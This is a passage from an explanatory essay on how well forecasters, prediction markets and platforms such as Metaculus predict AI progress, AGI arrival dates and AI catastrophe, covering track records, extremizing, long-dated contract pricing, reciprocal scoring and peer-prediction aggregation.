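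On some questions, the superforecasters are also no longer the more cautious group. In spring 2026 their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They had also given the earliest median date for AI beating the superforecasters' benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the panel's medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had likely drawn level with the superforecasters, so even 2028 may turn out to be too late.

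### Markets on AI results

Market prices on AI are harder to score, because a contract's rules can make it resolve No even when AI has achieved what the contract seems to describe. Polymarket's contract on the Olympiad gold ended with No at 99.9 cents, which was very accurate under the contract's rules but very inaccurate as a measure of what AI had done. Kalshi's price of 30 cents looks far better than the superforecasters' 2.3%, but its traders were betting on an event months away and had seen nearly three more years of AI progress.

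Insiders may have set market prices on release dates and model rankings, so an accurate price there would be poor evidence that traders with good records on other subjects had improved the forecast.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Forecasters earn good records partly by knowing how often things change, but that knowledge can mislead them in a field that changes faster. For example, a cautious forecaster might give every dramatic event a 10% chance, while a bold one might give it 30%.

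| How often such events happen | Cautious forecaster's Brier score | Bold forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | **0.09** | 0.13 |
| 50% of the time | 0.41 | **0.29** |

If a platform weights people by their results on the first kind of question, the cautious forecaster will have more influence on the second kind, where the bold one is much better. The 2022 tournament looks like a mild version of this, because superforecasters had earned their title on geopolitical questions, where the status quo usually holds.

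A separate track record for AI questions would correct the mistake, but it takes a long time to build. In the second row, the bold forecaster's lead is 0.12 and the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. By the rule of thumb from the section on track records, (2 × 0.2 / 0.12)², or about 11, independent questions would be enough to show the lead. AI questions are not independent, because one good new model can raise the scores on ten benchmarks in the same week. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions carry only as much information as

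$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions are worth 1.9, and no number of questions is ever worth more than 2. A platform would need results from several years in which progress ran at different speeds.

Knowledge of AI also goes out of date. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the two. Progress then followed the faster trend. Todd also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. Scores tend to grow by a steady multiple until they near the top, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

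General forecasting skill may make no difference to how much AI progress people expect. Murphy and colleagues split the public's answers by how accurate each person had been in other forecasting studies, and found that neither group expected systematically more progress than the other. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts on average, so choosing one of those groups would hardly have changed the result. But individual experts disagreed a great deal, and these differences accounted for about half of the total spread in the panel's forecasts. Some experts were therefore much closer to the outcome than the median forecast, but nobody could have identified them by their profession.

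The institute says it wants to identify the panel members who were most accurate on questions like the programming one and find out what they believe about other topics. Their accuracy on such questions would be a track record in AI itself. The superforecasters' early date for ForecastBench suggests this approach might work, since they were ahead of the experts on the question where they had the most direct experience.

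### Extremizing a biased crowd

Extremizing assumes that a crowd leans the right way but not far enough, and it makes the forecast worse if the crowd leans the wrong way. Suppose a crowd gives an AI milestone a 20% chance, and the platform multiplies the log odds by 1.5, the factor that did well in the Metaculus tests. The odds fall from 1/4 to 1/8, so the forecast drops to 11%, which is a larger error if the milestone is reached.

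| | Brier score at 20% | Brier score at 11% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone doesn't happen | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 better |
| The milestone happens | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.15 worse |

The loss is more than five times the gain. Extremizing helps here only if such milestones happen less than about 16% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. It would make the crowd's forecasts worse if events it put at 20% happened 20% of the time, and even worse if the crowd had underestimated the pace of AI progress.

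The damage can be much greater under the log score. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold would have become 0.4%, lowering their log score from −3.8 to −5.6.

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and respondents to the 2025 survey estimated the chance that each rating would rise during the year. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Moving the medians away from 50% with a factor of 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.271, because the gain on the two forecasts above 50% would have been smaller than the loss on the one below.

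In principle, a platform can avoid this by extremizing away from the base rate instead of from 50%. But nobody knows the base rate for a milestone that has no precedent, and the choice of base rate can determine whether the aggregate rises or falls. With a factor of 1.5, the crowd's 20% becomes 14% if the base rate is 36%, the share of Yes answers in Sevilla's Metaculus data, but 27% if the base rate is 10%.

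Individual forecasters can also be overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges differed so much that no outcome could fall within more than half of them, and Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. Respondents to the 2025 survey were better calibrated. According to Epoch AI's figures, their 80% ranges contained the true value 77% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

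A crowd that underestimates AI progress needs a correction that raises every forecast of progress. Adding 0.54 to the log odds, for example, moves 20% to 30% and 60% to 72%, whereas extremizing would lower the first and raise the second. The size of the shift would have to be estimated from past errors, and those errors change. Applying the lesson of the 2022 tournament and raising every benchmark forecast would have made the 2025 survey's median more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, but less accurate on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

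## Long-range forecasts such as the arrival of AGI

A platform can correct a crowd's bias only if it has a record of the crowd's past errors. No such record exists for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because the main questions about it haven't resolved. The same is true of global catastrophes. On these questions, a platform must therefore either ignore track records or use those from other topics. Forecasters may also wait years for a score or payout, and old forecasts can stay in the aggregate for a long time.

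### The Metaculus dates

Metaculus has two often-quoted questions about AGI. One asks when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI system, and the other concerns a more demanding "general" system. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must complete every task on a list to count as weakly general. The tasks include solving the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Between July and October 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts.

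| | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

In early 2020, the crowd's forecast date for weakly general AI was 2050. It moved to October 2042 about two years later and to January 2026 by 2023. It was still 2026 in early 2025, but has since moved more than a year later. The crowd expected to wait about three years in 2023, and about one year in 2026. The question's rules may explain part of the delay. AI has passed much harder mathematics tests than the SAT, but the question requires one system to pass every test, and somebody has to run them.

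The forecast date for general AI has recently moved the other way. It was July 2033 in February 2026, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), so it came forward by more than two and a half years within a few months.

Metaculus' question list shows how many people have forecast but not how recently. Newer forecasts count for more, so the newest 57 of the 1,800 forecasts on weakly general AI hold half the weight. The effective number of forecasters, by the formula given earlier, is about 164, which is still large, but most of the weight may belong to newcomers. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,591 forecasters in early 2025, and roughly 200 more joined over the next year and a half. If nobody else updated, those 200 would hold about 92% of the weight.

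Automatic withdrawal removes few old forecasts here, because it happens after a tenth of the question's lifetime, which is 18 years for a question that closes in 2200. The crowd gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which was at most a few months away and may already have passed. Some people probably expected an announcement within weeks, but some of that 25% may come from forecasts that nobody has revisited.

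### What track records do to the date

Nobody seems to have published an AGI date from Metaculus' best-scoring members or its Pro Forecasters. The Metaculus Prediction doesn't provide one either, because Metaculus hid it until a question closed, and the AGI question would not have closed until 2200. The best available evidence comes from superforecasters and experts who answered other versions of the question.

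The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, while AI specialists gave it 9%. For 2050 the figures were 20.5% and 46%, and for 2100 they were 75% and 87%. Only five AI specialists answered, compared with about 30 superforecasters.

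Other work from that period also found that superforecasters expected a later date. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that when researchers put the tournament superforecasters' numbers into Ajeya Cotra's model of when there will be enough computing power to train transformative AI, the median date was around 2090. Cotra had estimated 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. *Futures of Intelligence* gives the results of a separate panel of 43 superforecasters, who put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043 and 40% by 2070.

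By spring 2026 superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

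Those years assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the superforecasters' chance is about 40% by 2047, roughly twice what superforecasters in 2022 had given for 2050, and the experts' chance doesn't reach 50% until around 2057.

Choosing people for their general track record therefore seems to give a later date for AGI than Metaculus' open crowd does, by about 17 years in 2026. Part of that gap must come from the definitions, since LEAP's is strict about cost and covers every non-physical occupation. Part may come from who chooses to answer questions about AGI. Superforecasters gave much later dates than experts in 2022, but slightly earlier ones in 2026.

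AI experts don't necessarily forecast an early date for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the median forecast was a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. It also reports that these researchers have historically been too pessimistic about AI progress.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The 2022 tournament also asked about the risk of a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for 2100. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at about 2%, half the chance they gave one caused by nuclear weapons.

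The tournament's data don't support using the superforecasters' records as a reason to trust their lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-run risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. But only some of those questions were about AI, so the comparison could have missed a link between accuracy on AI and views on AI risk.

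The experts may also have given higher estimates because people who already feared a catastrophe were more likely to become experts on it or to accept the invitation. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Forecasters with good records also disagree. Samotsvety, a group known for winning forecasting contests, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. A later project recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The sceptical side, mainly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried side, all experts, put it at 20%. Choosing people by record could produce almost any answer in that range, depending on whose records count.

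Much of the disagreement about AI risk may come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In 2022, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did, which may partly explain their low estimates of AI risk.

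Superforecasters are less worried than experts about extreme harm, but not about less extreme harm. In the same 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

The outcome won't do much to settle whether the experts or the superforecasters were right about catastrophe. The experts gave an 80% chance that the world would reach 2100 without one, and the superforecasters gave 91%. If it does, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.14 to 1, after a wait of more than 70 years. Forecasts of extinction are a worse problem. Nobody would be left to receive a score if it happened, so a forecaster who cares only about their score should say 0%, whatever they believe.

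*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2026, on which AI models estimate catastrophic risks. Like the superforecasters, the models have good records on ordinary questions, but Alexander says researchers still need to find out how well their skill carries over to less traditional ones.

### Late scores and discounted prices

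A long question can earn forecasters few points even when it resolves early, because Metaculus spreads each score over the question's whole scheduled life. The question on weakly general AI, for example, has a scheduled life of 180 years. If it resolves in September 2027, 7.6 years after it opened, a forecaster who stayed 100 points ahead of the others throughout would earn about 4 points. If it had been scheduled to close in 2040, the same forecaster would earn about 38.

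In a market, a long wait changes the price. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance and can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay this much for a contract that pays $1 in ten years:

$$\frac{0.20 \times \$1}{1.05^{10}} = \$0.123$$

Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening values a Yes share at about 12 cents, not 20, because the payout is years away. (If the contract pays as soon as the event happens, and the event is about equally likely in each year, the share is worth 16 cents.) They value a No share at 49 cents instead of 80. They therefore won't buy Yes above 12 cents, and they won't buy No unless Yes costs more than 51 cents. They won't trade at prices in between, even those far from their own 20%.

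Few people will want to trade such a contract. A Yes share and a No share together cost $1 and will pay $1 when the contract resolves, a payout worth only 61 cents today. For both buyers to expect a profit, the buyer of Yes must put the probability at least 63 percentage points higher than the buyer of No does.

The best traders have the most reason to avoid long contracts. Someone who makes 20% a year on short-term questions would pay only 3 cents for the Yes share. Long contracts therefore tend to lose their most accurate traders first and keep those who ignore the returns they give up by waiting.

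Paying interest on held positions would fix most of this. If the exchange paid 4% a year on the money tied up, the trader who can earn 5% elsewhere would lose only about 1% a year by waiting. The range of prices at which they would not trade would shrink from 12–51 cents to about 18–28 cents. Interest would do less for the trader who can earn 20% elsewhere.

Even when contracts last months instead of years, market prices are a weak guide to timing. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied sets of Polymarket contracts on the same geopolitical question with different deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran in February 2026, traders gave a strike a 20% chance by the end of that month and a 75% chance by the end of the year. Across 282 such sets, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when the event would happen, and the rest concerned whether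 it would. A small group of large accounts made most of the profit from betting on dates, but their trades didn't help predict whether an event would happen within days after accounting for the current price. Most of the disagreement about the arrival of AGI is about timing, so these results are a reason for caution about market prices and about following the most successful traders on such questions.

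### Predicting the other group's answers

If outcomes arrive too late to reward forecasters, a platform can score them on something it can check sooner. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They would choose forecasters with strong records, split them into two separate groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Whoever comes closest wins the most. The best way to predict what careful people will say is usually to work out the answer carefully, so the method should reward effort even if the question never resolves.

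They tested it in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned each person to receive no reward for accuracy, to compete for prizes on a Brier score, or to compete to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who answered the same questions. The errors below are in standard deviations from the unrewarded group's average, and lower is better.

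| Group | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on the outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked as well as rewarding them for being right (outcome scoring). On a second measure, which covered people's full ranges as well as their middle estimates, it did slightly worse than outcome scoring but still better than no reward.

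The test's weakness as a guide to AGI forecasts is that its superforecasters were competing to predict outcomes that arrived within four weeks, so the people trying to match them were matching forecasts that would soon be checked against reality. In a tournament about 2050, each group would try to match the other, and neither would have its forecasts checked in this way.

Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares somewhat about the truth and somewhat about the prize. The best forecast in that model is a weighted average,

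$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

where $E[\theta]$ is the forecaster's own best estimate, $E[\bar f]$ is what they expect the others to say, and $\alpha$ and $\pi$ are the importance of the truth and of the prize. If everyone's information is unbiased, the two estimates are the same and the forecaster reports honestly. But suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and expects the others to say 20%. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, they will say 25%.

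The paper lists several ways for this to go wrong. People may expect their peers to be biased and copy the bias. They may ignore something only they know, although this matters less in large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. People may settle on an answer that everyone can guess, such as the first figure a web search gives. Friends on opposite teams may agree on their answers in advance. The paper suggests including forecasters whom everyone knows to be diligent, keeping team membership secret and requiring written reasons.

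None of these remedies corrects an error that both groups share. On the 2022 tournament's question about Olympiad gold, superforecasters said 2.3% and experts said 8.6%. A forecaster who said 5% would have been close to both groups, while one who said 50% would have been far closer to what happened but would have had one of the worst reciprocal scores.

The 2022 tournament also scored people on how well they predicted others' answers. Longterm Wiki reports that those who scored well tended to give lower estimates of risk, so choosing forecasters by this score would have lowered the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe. But people can score well because they know their colleagues' opinions, so a high score is little evidence that their lower estimates were right.

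LEAP's AGI question has a related weakness, because the panel's own opinion will settle it. Readers can easily mistake a forecast of what panellists will believe for a forecast of what will happen. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, when the institute launched the panel in 2025, it reported the answers to a similar question as plain probabilities of the outcome, and corrected this after readers objected.

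### Agreement with peers, and short questions as tests

A platform can also look for signs of skill in forecasts it already has. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) scored each person by comparing their forecasts with everyone else's over many questions, without using any outcomes. It then averaged the forecasts of the top tenth of people, or the top ten people if that was more, with or without extremizing. On 14 sets of real forecasts, this was consistently more accurate than four other methods that don't need track records, and the choice among five scoring formulas made little difference.

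The method works because crowds usually lean the right way, so agreeing with the crowd is a sign of accuracy. If the crowd leans the wrong way, the method makes the error worse. Suppose 90 people give AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and ten give it 60%. The plain average is 15%. If the crowd's other answers follow the same pattern, the method will keep the people who said 10%, and extremizing by a factor of 2, as Wang and colleagues did, will lower their forecast to about 1%. The ten dissenters will have no influence, whether they were careless or had noticed something the others missed.

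Of these tests, only short-term questions compare forecasts with real outcomes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests using them together with reciprocal scoring. A tournament would attach a reciprocal question to every long-range one, so that forecasters get feedback in days, and would also ask about early signs of the long-run event. The paper recommends signs that are closely related to the event but not to one another. Several AI benchmarks that all rise with each new model would therefore be a poor set. The paper also advises trusting scores based on other people's opinions only where they help to predict real outcomes.

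Choosing the signs is difficult. Nobody can measure how closely a sign is related to the arrival of AGI until AGI arrives, so the simplest sets of questions rely on experts' hunches. A person who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may also know little about the obstacles that come after the benchmarks, and the near-zero correlations from the 2022 tournament are the only direct evidence so far. More evidence will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Researchers can then see whether the most accurate forecasters over three years were also the most accurate over eight.
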